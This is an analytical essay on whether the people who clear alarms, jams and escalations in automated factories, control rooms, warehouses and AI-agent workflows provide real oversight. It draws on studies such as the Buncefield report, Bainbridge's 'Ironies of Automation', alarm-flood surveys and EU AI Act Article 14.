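# Does Human Exception Handling in Automated Systems Amount to Oversight?

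## How people come to handle the exceptions

Exception handling is the work people do on exceptions, the cases that an automated system stops on, rejects or passes to a person. An exception may be a strip of rubber lying crooked in a tyre machine, or a box of goods on a floor where robots drive. People who mainly do this work are exception handlers, though hardly any of them carry that title. Their employers call them operators, technicians, supervisors or responders. They work in factories, power-grid control rooms, fuel depots and warehouses, and companies have started to create similar jobs around AI systems. Managers and regulators tend to regard exception handlers as a check on the automation because these workers are close to it while it runs.

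In *Charlie and the Semi-Automated Factory*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed six months of logs from a tyre-building machine in a large plant. The machine winds layers of rubber and textile onto drums and produces a tyre about every 79 seconds. When a layer goes on out of line, the machine stops and an alarm appears on the operator's screen. The operator reads the alarm, then either changes a setting, such as the pressure on the material, or straightens the material by hand, and the machine starts again. Across all types of alarm, the same alarm came back after a little over ten minutes on average, or about eight tyres later.

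The person who cleared the jam learned that this layer was crooked and that a particular nudge got the line moving again, but learned much less about why the layer was crooked. Rubber stretches and shrinks with heat and humidity, sensors misread, mechanical parts fail, and material arrives in the wrong size. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, but the restart looks the same after any of them.

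Operators do seem to learn something. Some changed settings before any alarm came, and Park and colleagues found that alarms took about 1.5 seconds longer to return for each extra percentage point in the share of a shift's changes made in advance. That is a modest gain on a ten-minute interval, and it comes from eight operators on one machine.

### What a shift looks like

The tyre operators worked eight hours at a stretch. Over the 68 days with complete logs, the machine recorded 1.27 million alarms of 596 types and produced 57,141 tyres, about 22 alarms per tyre. In the same period the operators changed settings 44,405 times, roughly once for every 29 alarms. It is hard to know how the remaining alarms were resolved. Operators dealt with some by hand, but one change may have settled several alarms at once, and operators may have let others pass. They had about a minute to respond if they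 were to keep to the normal pace, and they could move each setting only between fixed limits.

The machine recorded the time, type and duration of each alarm, and the value of each setting before and after a change. It did not record what the operator believed the cause to be. It also did not record which alarm a change was meant to fix, so the researchers had to guess by matching times and machine parts.

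Handling exceptions in a factory can also involve more communication than manual work. In *Of chips and men*, Blanc-Brude and Defélix (2024) observed 33 people at work in a highly automated chip plant, where robots on the ceiling carry batches between machines. The operators attend to broken equipment, false alarms and blocked batches. To free a batch, an operator has to find the right contact person, gather information from several tools and people, and decide whether the anomaly is real. Operators need prior authorisation to do manual work on a machine. At the end of the shift, they report on what happened and pass urgent matters to the next team. The operators estimated that disturbances took up two thirds of their work, while management estimated 10 to 15%. Even if the operators exaggerated, a gap that wide suggests that managers did not know how the operators spent their time.

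Work in a control room is less even. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) lists the usual tasks of an operator in a process plant: monitoring the process, managing alarms, diagnosing problems and taking control actions. How much time each task takes depends heavily on whether anything is going wrong. Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, followed three operators of the Australian electricity network, each at a desk with seven screens. On a normal day they monitored their own part of the grid and spoke little. When something unexpected happened in training, they had to talk constantly with colleagues, some in a second control room near Sydney, and search hundreds of text documents for the right procedure. Operators can have very little time to respond. In September 2016 the whole state of South Australia lost power 90 seconds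 after bad weather damaged a line.

Alarms fill much of the quieter time too. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compared a recommended average of 144 alarms a day, one every ten minutes, with actual averages between 900 and 2,000, depending on the industry. Those figures are old, but they suggest how far alarm rates can exceed what a person can attend to.

Operators are also limited in what they may do about an alarm. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for the control room of a particle accelerator, treats an alarm, taken at face value, as a status that the operator must return to normal. An operator who notices that the alarm's frequency or timing suggests an equipment problem refers it to technicians, who diagnose it.

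The most detailed account of a control-room shift comes from *Buncefield*, a report by British regulators, the COMAH Competent Authority, on the causes of the 2005 explosion at a fuel depot in Hertfordshire. The supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes 84 hours in a week, and took breaks when they could. They had one screen for the tank gauges and could fully view only one tank at a time, with others in windows stacked behind it. They relied on alarms to control the filling of the tanks, and they had no direct reading of the flow rate for two of the three incoming pipelines.

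Supervisors at Buncefield tried to allow 15 minutes, unpaid, for handover between shifts. The handover form covered only one pipeline and recorded only the situation at the end of the shift, so it left out problems that had been fixed earlier. The site also had an electronic defect log, which the supervisors did not use consistently. Although Buncefield should not be treated as a typical control room, any operation that runs in shifts faces the handover problem, because the incoming person does not know about anything the outgoing person neither writes down nor mentions.

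Exceptions in warehouses are often items that have fallen on the floor. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, mobile robots carry racks of goods to people at fixed stations, and items occasionally fall off. Amazon calls the people who find them amnesty responders. Gregory Moss, a robotics technician at a Californian site, described the routine for Amazon. He switches on a vest that signals his position, walks out while the robots slow down or steer around him, retrieves the item and enters it back into the system. He was one of 25 to 30 people on his shift who wore the vest. The only record he mentions is the item's return to stock, which helps people find the item but doesn't show why it fell.

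This is company publicity, so it conveys the outline of the job better than its pressures. Amazon also lists flow control specialists, robotic floor monitors and reliability maintenance engineers among the jobs that robots have created. Judging by their titles, at least some of these people look at the traffic or the machines as a whole, so someone other than the amnesty responder may work out why things keep falling.

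### What designers leave over

Engineers automate the tasks they can specify in advance and people do the rest, a job that nobody set out to design. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this point in 1983, and it still describes the tyre machine, where people step in to handle complex errors and steps that are hard to automate. Etherton and McKenzie (2001) note in *The Machine Operator's Jammed-Feedstock-Clearing Task* that most machines cannot unjam themselves, so workers must do it. They were writing for a US government safety institute, because workers who reach into jammed machines sometimes die.

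Attempts to eliminate the work left over for people have gone badly. Kleifgen and Frenz-Belken (1996), in *Problem-Solving At A Circuit-Board Assembly Machine*, retell the story of a General Motors plant whose robots smashed cars, sprayed paint everywhere and dismembered one another, until the company went back to hiring skilled workers to run the machinery. That case is old, but the chip plant had some twenty more years of automation behind it, and one of its operators remarked that "algorithms are created for an ideal world". Disturbances there had become less severe but more numerous.

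When engineers specify another exception, the machine can take it over, leaving human handlers with the ones nobody has yet described well. Etherton and McKenzie describe monitors that compare the force in a metal press with its normal pattern and stop the machine at once when the force is too high. The most sophisticated versions feed the data back to the controller, which adjusts the process by itself.

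If exceptions collect where the designers' understanding ran out, the people who handle them ought to be the first to see what is wrong with the system. This is a fair reason for optimism, but handlers often lack the time to look. Etherton and McKenzie observe that attention after a jam too often goes entirely to getting production running again.

### Flags, faults and repairs

A flag is any signal the system uses to mark a case for human attention, such as an alarm, a stop or a request for help. The Lean Enterprise Institute's *Automatic Line Stop* describes a simple flag, in which sensors and switches halt an automated line when they detect something abnormal. The person only has to notice that the line has stopped.

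Some faults trigger no alarm, so people who wait for one have no reason to check the equipment. At Buncefield, at 03:05 on 11 December 2005, the level gauge on one tank stuck while petrol was still flowing in. Three alarms depended on the gauge's reading, which had stopped rising, so none of them could sound. An independent switch should have shut off the flow at a higher level, but it was inoperable. The tank was overflowing by 05:37, and the vapour exploded shortly after six.

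Faults also differ in how far they reach. A local fault affects one case and ends once somebody corrects it. If a badly placed box slips off a warehouse rack, a responder may well resolve the fault by returning the box to stock. A systemic fault comes from the design, the settings, the data or the organisation, and it recurs until somebody changes the cause. Kleifgen and Frenz-Belken filmed an example in a small circuit-board factory, where a robot arm was placing components on a new board. One component was larger than the space the customer's design gave it, so every board built to that design would have had the same problem.

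To someone on the floor, an isolated mistake and a recurring fault can look identical. A fallen box might be one person's slip, or it might be the tenth that week from racks that the software overfills, and a worker has to look at more than one box to tell which.

The remaining distinction is between clearing a fault, which means putting one case right so that work can go on, and correcting it, which means changing the cause so that the fault stops recurring. At Buncefield, people repeatedly cleared a fault that needed correcting. The gauge stuck 14 times in a little over three months before the explosion. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes they called in the maintenance contractor. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, nobody ever properly identified why it stuck.

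The circuit-board workers did better. Within six and a half minutes, a machine operator and his supervisor adapted a machine part so that the arm could handle a component it had failed to pick up, and recommended that the customer change the board's design. It helped that they were building prototypes, where the customer has good reason to want to hear about mistakes. But they could only recommend the change, since the design belonged to someone else.

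Kikuo Suehiro writes in a handbook on short machine stoppages that today's equipment is so sophisticated that factory-floor workers can seldom tackle the causes by themselves, and that whole departments or factories should take them on. But Lean Manufacturing Online's *How is a Minor Stop Defined?* says that people do not try to eliminate minor stops, such as bottles jamming on a conveyor, because each one is so quick to deal with.

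A restart does not prove that the repair was complete. In *Modeling Operator Involvement in Automated Production*, Wilch, Vogel-Heuser and colleagues (2024) warn that operators may fix only part of a problem or introduce a new fault during the repair. They attribute this partly to missing sensors and to control software that cannot detect the fault, so people find the root cause late or identify it imprecisely.

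### The same job around AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools, with little human direction. Engineers have begun to try agents on the exceptions that automation leaves to people. *OperAItor* (2026) applies them to a simulated chemical process with 22 alarms, where several alarms may come from a single equipment fault and answering each one separately would not address the cause. Meanwhile, people are starting to handle exceptions for agents, in jobs much like the tyre operator's. When an agent gets stuck, or an automated monitor flags something it is doing, the case is passed to a person, which is called an escalation. The person decides the case and lets the work continue. One difference that may matter a lot is that a plausible wrong answer from an agent may stop nothing, whereas a crooked strip of rubber stops the machine.

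A good deal of safety planning depends on whether people in these jobs detect and correct faults in the system as a whole or only clear the fault in front of them. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, allows a hazardous site to count an operator's response to an alarm as cutting the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to 10, or by more if the arrangement meets a stricter standard. This credit is narrow and fairly sensible. It applies to a particular alarm, triggered by a sensor, with an action for the operator to take.

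If handlers mostly clear what the system flags, a site can have a full shift of skilled, attentive people who answer every alarm within a minute, and still have nobody in a position to notice a stuck gauge that triggers no alarm. Organisations are nevertheless tempted to claim that a system is under human oversight because people on shift deal with its problems. Lawmakers rely on people in a similar way when they require human oversight of AI, as the European Union does for high-risk systems.

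## What exception handling would need to do to count as oversight

Oversight is an arrangement that lets people detect systemic faults and get them corrected or get the system stopped. It has to be an arrangement because the person who notices a fault often can't change its cause. A good arrangement may run for years without a serious fault to find, and it still counts as oversight during those years. But an ability nobody has used is hard to verify, so a company that claims to have oversight ought to be able to name faults its people have caught, or tests in which they caught faults planted on purpose.

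A stop counts as stopping the system only if somebody can keep the system off until the cause of the stop has changed. The routine stops that exception handlers clear don't meet this condition.

### Clearing, monitoring, control and blame

Clearing is the easiest of these to tell apart from oversight, because it leaves the cause in place. Monitoring comes closer, but *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that a mere observer can only watch a risk turn into harm. Some people have what the paper calls pseudo-options, as when their stop button doesn't work or their colleagues routinely ignore whatever they do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains that monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and people notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention then depends on whether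 they are able to act, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness, and on whether a suitable action is feasible at the time. An operator could therefore monitor well and still have no way to act on what he found.

Real-time control means acting on a process while it runs. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on one patient. The correction may save the patient's life, but the next report comes from the same model with the same weakness. By contrast, an auditor who visits four times a year has no real-time control but may be able to get a faulty system withdrawn.

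On the account that Sterz and colleagues adopt, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she could affect it, knew enough about the situation, and was in control of her own actions. But an organisation can blame someone who meets none of these conditions, and Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers sometimes become scapegoats for failures that belong to designers or managers. In an experiment about a drone crash, reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. These feelings don't settle who is responsible, but they suggest that people in a nominal oversight role can sense how little it allows them to do.

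### Rival definitions

Some definitions of oversight are much looser. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) counts any mechanism through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Intervening is enough on its own, so a tyre operator exercises oversight under this definition every time he straightens a strip of rubber. The definition covers these activities whether or not they work. Mitchell and colleagues don't think meeting it makes oversight reliable, and most of their paper is about what undermines oversight. They are especially concerned about users of AI agents, who are supposed to check the agent's work while finishing their own task.

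Sterz and colleagues treat that separate matter in detail. They begin with supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects, and take the main purpose to be reducing risk. They then argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power.** The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
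- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- **Self-control.** The person can choose that action and carry it through, which someone severely short of sleep, or bored into inattention, may be unable to do.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests.

The first three are also their conditions for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and they do not specify how much is enough for a given setting.

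These conditions help identify what an exception handler lacks. Time pressure like that on the tyre operators can weaken both knowledge and causal power. Intentions can be a problem even when everyone is conscientious. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to hire the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the software that ranks them, two duties that may conflict. An exception handler can face a similar conflict, because halting a line to look for a cause reduces the output he is there to protect.

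One of their suggestions is that software could preselect the outputs a person reviews, for instance by leaving out job applicants whom the system has obviously assessed fairly. This gives the reviewer more time for each remaining case, but it suits local faults better than systemic ones. If the preselection makes systematic errors, nobody looks at the affected cases.

Researchers also disagree about where oversight ends. Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer may have extra duties, such as monitoring system performance or making engineering decisions, but that these are not part of oversight. That view would exclude much of the work of correcting systemic faults. Two of those researchers, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, later joined Gaube's group, which counts this work as "systemic oversight". The group gives the example of a designer who watches for a gradual decline in a model's performance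 across many tasks and eventually retrains it. It distinguishes this from real-time oversight of single outputs and from compliance oversight, in which, for example, a hospital officer uses patient reports to insist on retraining.

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate human activity aimed at sufficiently reducing the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People, often as part of a larger organisation, monitor the system and intervene where necessary, and they succeed if harm becomes less frequent and less severe. The least demanding way to do this is handover, in which people take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Exception handling closely resembles handover. By this definition, a company that appoints and trains people to take over difficult cases in order to reduce risk does have oversight of a kind.

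That is a reasonable use of the word, and anyone who prefers it can ask instead whether exception handling amounts to *systemic* oversight. The case for the narrower definition is that when a company tells the public its system is under human oversight, most people will probably assume that someone would notice if the system went wrong in the same way every time.

Gaube and colleagues also insist that oversight doesn't arise incidentally, and that organisations have to assign and train people for it. The narrower definition doesn't require formal assignment, but it does require oversight to be dependable. An operator who happens to spot a design flaw helps the company, but the company can't count on that happening again.

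### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, so as to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the system must enable the people assigned to this task, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

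- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it, with a view to detecting and addressing anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

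This obligation does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as education and the administration of justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The stated reasons are that the technical standards and the national authorities are late.

The same regulation took machinery, including factory and warehouse machines, out of the Act's main regime and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Under the regulation, AI intended solely for automation, or for quality control unrelated to safety, has no safety function, though it could still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. Even so, much of the AI involved in ordinary jams and stoppages will probably fall outside the high-risk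 rules.

It is unclear whether an exception handler could satisfy Article 14. An "anomaly" could be one strange output or a pattern that takes months to emerge. The power to override applies to particular situations, which suits someone who works case by case. Article 14's list doesn't expressly require overseers to look at cases the system hasn't flagged. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains difficult to set clear standards for when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system's limitations well enough.

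The Act gives the search for patterns mainly to the provider, usually the company that developed the system. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 72*, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, in order to improve the system and take any corrective action in good time (*Recital 155*). Together, these provisions come much nearer to the narrower definition than Article 14 does alone. However, they work together only if information from the workplace reaches the provider, and *Chapter IX* says only that the organisations using the system "may" supply the data. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* does require those organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

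Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU AI Act's approach to oversight looks ill-suited to AI agents meant to operate largely without people. They also note that Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and an agent is not necessarily one.

### The argument against counting exception handling as oversight

A silent fault is one that raises no flag, like the stuck gauge at Buncefield on the night of the explosion. With that term in place, the argument has four premises:

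1. Exception handlers see mainly flagged cases.
2. Systemic faults show in silent faults or in patterns across many cases.
3. Exception handlers clear cases without reaching the causes.
4. Oversight requires that people can detect systemic faults and get them corrected or the system stopped.

It follows, according to the argument, that exception handling alone is not oversight.

The first three premises are empirical, and any of them could be true of one workplace and false of another. The fourth is a definition, so evidence can't refute it, although a critic can reject it as a poor account of what people want from oversight. The definition still allows exception handling to count as oversight if, for example, the handlers in a control room regularly notice unflagged faults and get the causes changed.

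The premise about where systemic faults show up is a generalisation, though it too may look true by definition, because a systemic fault recurs until somebody changes its cause. Someone who knows what to look for can recognise such a fault from a single case. The circuit-board workers needed only one board to see that a component was too big for its space. The premise is probably less true of visible mechanical faults like that one than of errors in data or settings.

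Handlers who see only flagged cases will miss silent faults, but they could in principle notice when a flagged fault keeps recurring. The supervisors at Buncefield, for example, knew that their gauge kept sticking. The argument therefore also has to assume that the cases are so scattered across shifts, machines and people that nobody adds them up, or that those who do see the pattern can't get anyone to act on it. This is often plausible, but it still needs evidence from studies of what happens to recurring faults.

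The argument is stronger than this gap suggests, because oversight requires both detecting problems and having the power to correct or stop them, and handlers who lack either don't provide it. To refute the argument for a particular workplace, someone would have to show that its handlers find systemic faults and get the causes removed. The first depends partly on what control-room operators notice without an alarm, and the best evidence for the second comes from factory floors.

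### Three invented cases

In a hypothetical parcel depot, an automatic scale reads every parcel a kilogram light, so every label shows the wrong weight and postage. The conveyor never stops for this fault because the labels still scan. A handler clears every jam within a minute and picks up hundreds of mislabelled parcels a week, but she has nothing to compare the labels with. Gaube and colleagues list a mismatch between a system's output and a valid external benchmark as one sign overseers can use. Here, a second scale would be enough to provide that benchmark.

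This handler doesn't meet the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for oversight. She has self-control and good intentions, and she can stop the belt, but she doesn't know that there is a reason to. Nobody is overseeing the scale, however good she is at her job. Mitchell and colleagues use a looser definition, under which she provides oversight because she intervenes in the system all day. If the word covers her, knowing that a system has oversight gives us very little idea whether anyone will find the fault.

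A second depot has given its handler a stop button that halts the whole building. The sorting arm there cracks glass medicine vials inside boxes that look undamaged. Patients complain to their pharmacies and the pharmacies claim on their insurance, but nobody tells the depot, so the handler, who could end the harm at any moment, doesn't know about it.

This arrangement would look good on inspection. Sterz and colleagues remark that Article 14's requirement for a stop button is highly concrete, while its requirement to understand the system's limitations is vague. An inspector can press the button to see whether it works, but it is much harder to check that the handler would know when to press it. If the breakages were discovered, she would also be easy to blame, since she had the power to prevent them. She would not be responsible on Sterz and colleagues' account, because she had no way of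 knowing about them. The depot has no oversight of this fault until it sends the complaints to someone who can use the button.

The third depot is the hardest to judge. Its handlers clear each jam and think no more about it, but they enter every one in a pooled record, a log of the exceptions all handlers have seen over time. An engineer reads the record every Friday. After a month she sees that most of the jams involve the same kind of padded envelope at the same bend in the conveyor. She has the bend rebuilt, and those jams stop.

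No handler in this depot detected or corrected a systemic fault, but other people clearly did both with the help of the handlers' entries. The strongest objection to the argument is therefore that oversight belongs to the whole arrangement. On this view, it makes no sense to test the handlers by themselves, just as nobody expects a nurse who records temperatures on a ward to discover an epidemic alone.

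The objection has good support. Gaube and colleagues hold that effective oversight often has to be distributed, with an operator checking single outputs, an expert reviewing borderline cases and developers studying the system's behaviour over time. One person may fill several of these roles. Someone in a real-time role who finds a risk she can't deal with can pass it to the people responsible for the system as a whole. The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set fit distributed oversight less well, because they apply to individuals. Several people can share responsibility if each meets the conditions. For simplicity, Sterz and colleagues leave out groups whose members meet them only jointly, though they say their account could be adapted. The depot would need that adaptation if the engineer could only recommend a new bend and the manager who approves the work never read the record.

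The definition of oversight refers to an arrangement, so it is compatible with most of this. The third depot has oversight, and its handlers are part of it, but exception handling is not sufficient for oversight. The oversight would end if the engineer left and nobody replaced her, even though the handlers would keep doing the same work and adding to the record. It may well survive if she stayed and sensors filled in the record instead of the handlers. Handlers are harder to replace when they write down what sensors miss, such as what they think caused the jam, which the tyre machine's logs did not include.

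The depot's oversight is also limited to faults that cause exceptions. If its scale read a kilogram too low, the engineer could study the record of jams every Friday for years without discovering the error. It is therefore better to ask which faults an arrangement can detect than whether a site has oversight in general.

The objection is easy to stretch too far, because almost every organisation employs somebody who could in principle have read the log. Buncefield had an electronic defect log and a maintenance contractor, and someone might have called the two together an oversight arrangement. Spreading a duty across people can also weaken it. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two appointed overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse. An organisation that relies on the whole arrangement should therefore be able to say who reads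 the pooled record, how often, and who has the authority to change the cause once the reader finds a pattern.

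## Faults that raise no alarm, and what control-room operators notice

If exception handlers see mainly flagged cases, as the argument's first premise holds, then the flags limit what these people can catch. A short formula gives the limit:

share of faults caught = share of faults flagged × share of flagged faults handled rightly

Suppose a parcel depot handles 10,000 parcels a day, and 200 of them carry the wrong postage. The system flags 300 parcels, of which 120 are faulty. The handler corrects all 120 and releases the other 180, so the second share is 100%. But the first share is only 60%, because the system missed 80 faulty parcels, which leave the building uncorrected.

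Then a sensor that measures the parcels begins to drift. Another 200 parcels a day get the wrong postage, and the system flags none of them because it checks them with the same sensor. The handler still receives 300 parcels a day, of which 120 are faulty, and still judges every one correctly. The depot now has 400 faulty parcels a day and catches 120 of them, so the share caught has fallen from 60% to 30%. She could find this out only by checking parcels that the system had passed.

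Her manager would see the same perfect record before and after the drift. *Managing the unexpected* looks for data that predict whether operators will respond correctly to alarms, and it mentions acknowledgements, response times and the number of alarms. These are sensible measures for that purpose, but they all depend on an alarm going off.

It is also generous to assume that the handler is perfect. When the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) lets a site count an operator's response as cutting a risk by a factor of 10, it assumes that the response fails no more than one time in ten. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, complains that risk studies often claim this figure without real justification. If the handler got 90% of the flagged faults right, the depot would catch 54% of all faults before the drift and 27% after it. After the drift, training her to perfection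 would add three percentage points, while repairing the sensor would add 27.

The formula leaves out faults that people notice without a flag. A fuller version would add the share of faults that raise no flag, multiplied by the fraction of those that somebody notices anyway. If people at the depot spotted a quarter of the silent faults, and the handler again caught every flagged one, the depot would catch 70% of all faults before the drift and 47.5% after it. The premise therefore assumes that people notice hardly any silent faults. That is probably true of the parcel handler, because the parcels she would need to look at never reach her. It is less obvious for control-room operators, whose instruments show the state of the plant whether or not an alarm has sounded.

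### Bainbridge's reasons to expect little

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic reasons for doubting that operators will notice much. The paper is mostly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft.

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, and concludes that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. People therefore can't do the basic job of watching for rare abnormalities, and the plant needs an automatic alarm with a sound signal.

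Someone also has to notice when the alarm system itself stops working. Operators are poorly suited to this because people don't closely check equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers have traditionally tried to make operators pay attention by having them keep a log, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She suggests "alarms on alarms" where necessary. These would help with known ways an alarm can fail, such as a broken wire, but would help less with a gauge that sticks at a plausible reading, as the one at Buncefield did.

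Automatic control can also hide a fault while it develops. If a tank has a small leak and a controller keeps the liquid at a set level, the controller opens the inlet valve further as the leak grows, and the level on the operator's screen stays where it should be. The level starts to fall only once the valve is fully open, by which time the leak may be serious. *OperAItor* similarly warns that the controllers in its simulated plant may already be at their limits when the alarms appear. A better controller can therefore hide a fault for longer. Bainbridge suggests that the automation should also monitor unusual movements, which in this example would mean the position of the valve. She also thinks that automatic systems should fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse.

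The last part of the argument is that operators who have only watched a process for years lose the fine timing needed to control it by hand. If they have to take over, they may make the process oscillate, and then find it hard to tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or their own clumsiness. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also becomes harder to recall when nobody uses it, and classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them manually, which later generations could not be expected to have.

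She also argued that if a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, the operator can't verify those decisions as they happen. He can only judge whether they look acceptable, so a wrong decision that looks acceptable will pass.

Some of these steps have better support than others. The half-hour limit comes from experiments. For fading skill, Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators changed a process more smoothly than inexperienced ones, but those studies show the value of experience, not how fast skill fades. For fading knowledge, she mostly appeals to common sense, asking readers to think of a school subject they haven't considered since the exam. That is persuasive enough, but it doesn't show whether an operator needs practice every week or every year.

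She also concedes that when alarms are frequent throughout the day, operators get plenty of experience of controlling the process and thinking about it. Her argument is strongest for very reliable systems that hardly ever need anyone. An exception handler dealing with the tyre machine's constant alarms is unlikely to lose attention because too little happens. If he misses a silent fault, it is more likely because he has no time to look for one.

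### An experiment with failing pumps

In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (2015), Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear energy lab, tested how well people cope when automation fails. Sixteen of the laboratory's employees, only four of whom had experience as process operators, ran a simulated chemical plant. The participants had to supply two customers with a made-up chemical at the right concentration, which meant keeping seven temperatures, tank levels and concentrations within range.

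The participants trained for a day and came back for four more sessions. In each session they worked for 20 minutes at each of four levels of automation. At the manual level they did everything. At the intermediate level the computer proposed actions for them to approve or dismiss. At the adaptable level they chose which groups of tasks to hand over to the computer. At the automatic level the computer ran the whole plant unless they stepped in.

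Every 20-minute trial included two ordinary changes, such as a customer asking for a stronger mixture, and two pump faults. In one kind of fault, a pump gradually lost flow, with no explicit indication until a value went out of range and the screen highlighted it. The researchers measured how long the plant spent out of range in the minute after each event.

| Level of automation | Seconds out of range after an ordinary change | Seconds out of range after a pump fault | Average safety shutdowns after a pump fault |
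|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 | 0.06 |
| Intermediate | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.06 |
| Adaptable | 2.2 | 11.9 | 0.11 |
| Automatic | 1.0 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

Automation helped a lot with the ordinary changes but made the effects of faults worse. After a pump failed, the plant spent nearly three times as long out of range at the automatic level as at the manual level. This supports Bainbridge's view that people who are already controlling a process cope better with a fault than people who have only been watching it.

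Part of the difference may come from an extra step at the automatic level, where participants had to switch the pump to manual before they could adjust it. A couple of clicks are unlikely to have taken eleven seconds, though, so participants were probably also slower to notice the fault or to work out what to do.

The results on awareness are much less clear. The simulation froze three times in each trial, and participants answered questions about which values were out of range and what had happened in the previous three minutes. On recent events, they averaged 5.81 out of 6 at the manual level and 5.73 at the automatic level. On current values, they scored lowest at the manual level, at 6.83 out of 7, although the question was harder there because more values were out of range. Le Blanc and colleagues conclude that more automation led to poorer awareness, but the 0.08-point gap on recent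 events is weak evidence for that.

The experiment couldn't test the half-hour limit, since each trial lasted 20 minutes and something happened about every five minutes. It also couldn't test the loss of skill over years. The participants were still improving, and the average time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day of trials to 8.1 on the fourth. So automation made people worse at dealing with faults before boredom or forgetting could have had much effect. If those effects are as strong as Bainbridge believed, a real operator who has watched a reliable plant for ten years could do considerably worse.

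Individual results also varied widely around the averages. After a fault, the best participant let the plant go out of range for an average of 2 seconds and the worst for 35. One person had 23 safety shutdowns in 29 trials. Le Blanc and colleagues recommend repeating the work with real nuclear operators in a realistic control room, which seems right, because we can't infer how a trained crew would perform from sixteen laboratory employees.

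### How many alarms operators get

Many control rooms are noisy, unlike the quiet display that Bainbridge's operator watches. In the late 1990s, two British engineers, Bransby and Jenkinson, surveyed alarm systems in chemical and power plants for HSE. In *Alarming performance* (1998), they warn that a poor alarm system can cause operators to miss critical events, and that this had contributed to several major accidents. Atkinson cites their survey and later industry guidance for an average of two to four alarms every ten minutes. The Energy Institute gives higher averages of five to nine.

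An operator could probably handle either average if the alarms came evenly, but they come in floods. The Energy Institute lists peaks of 180 to 350 alarms in ten minutes, against a recommended maximum of 10. At the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators routinely ignored alarms. They received 300 to 400 on a normal day and 8,500 during one incident.

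More recent figures are no better. In Chemical Processing's *When Alarms Stop Warning and Start Failing*, the consultant David Strobhar describes an oil refinery operator who switches on a control program at the start of a shift. The operator gets 230 alarms in the next five minutes and, half an hour into the event, 340 in five minutes. Strobhar wrote this more than 25 years after the industry first issued guidance on the problem. Factory machines can also produce frequent alarms. The tyre machine averaged about 13 a minute, day and night.

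Strobhar estimates that on a unit whose alarms nobody has reviewed, 40 to 50% require no action or duplicate another alarm. Plants keep these alarms partly because people fear removing one they will later need. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity and one of them went off 921 times in a week. When the company reviewed its system, it removed a quarter of the alarms and changed another 15%, and the average alarm rate fell by 26%.

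Floods like these reduce the second share in the formula. When gas surged onto the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform in 2010, the equipment set off multiple alarms as designed. According to Atkinson, the alarms overwhelmed the operator on duty, who had 18 months' experience, and nobody sounded the general alarm.

Even in calmer conditions, it can be hard to say what the right response to an alarm is. Atkinson had 13 qualified operators run the same 90-minute simulation, which produced 28 alarms at about the average industry rate. On a questionnaire that plants use to judge their alarm systems, the operators rated each alarm as requiring an action, requiring a check, worth noting, of little use, or a nuisance. Their agreement was 0.175, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no agreement beyond chance. For one alarm, five operators thought they needed to act, three thought they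 should check something, four noted it and one called it a nuisance. Atkinson takes this as evidence against the questionnaire, and its categories may well be vague. But the operators had at least three years' experience and saw the same alarm in the same circumstances, so they probably did disagree to some extent about what it required.

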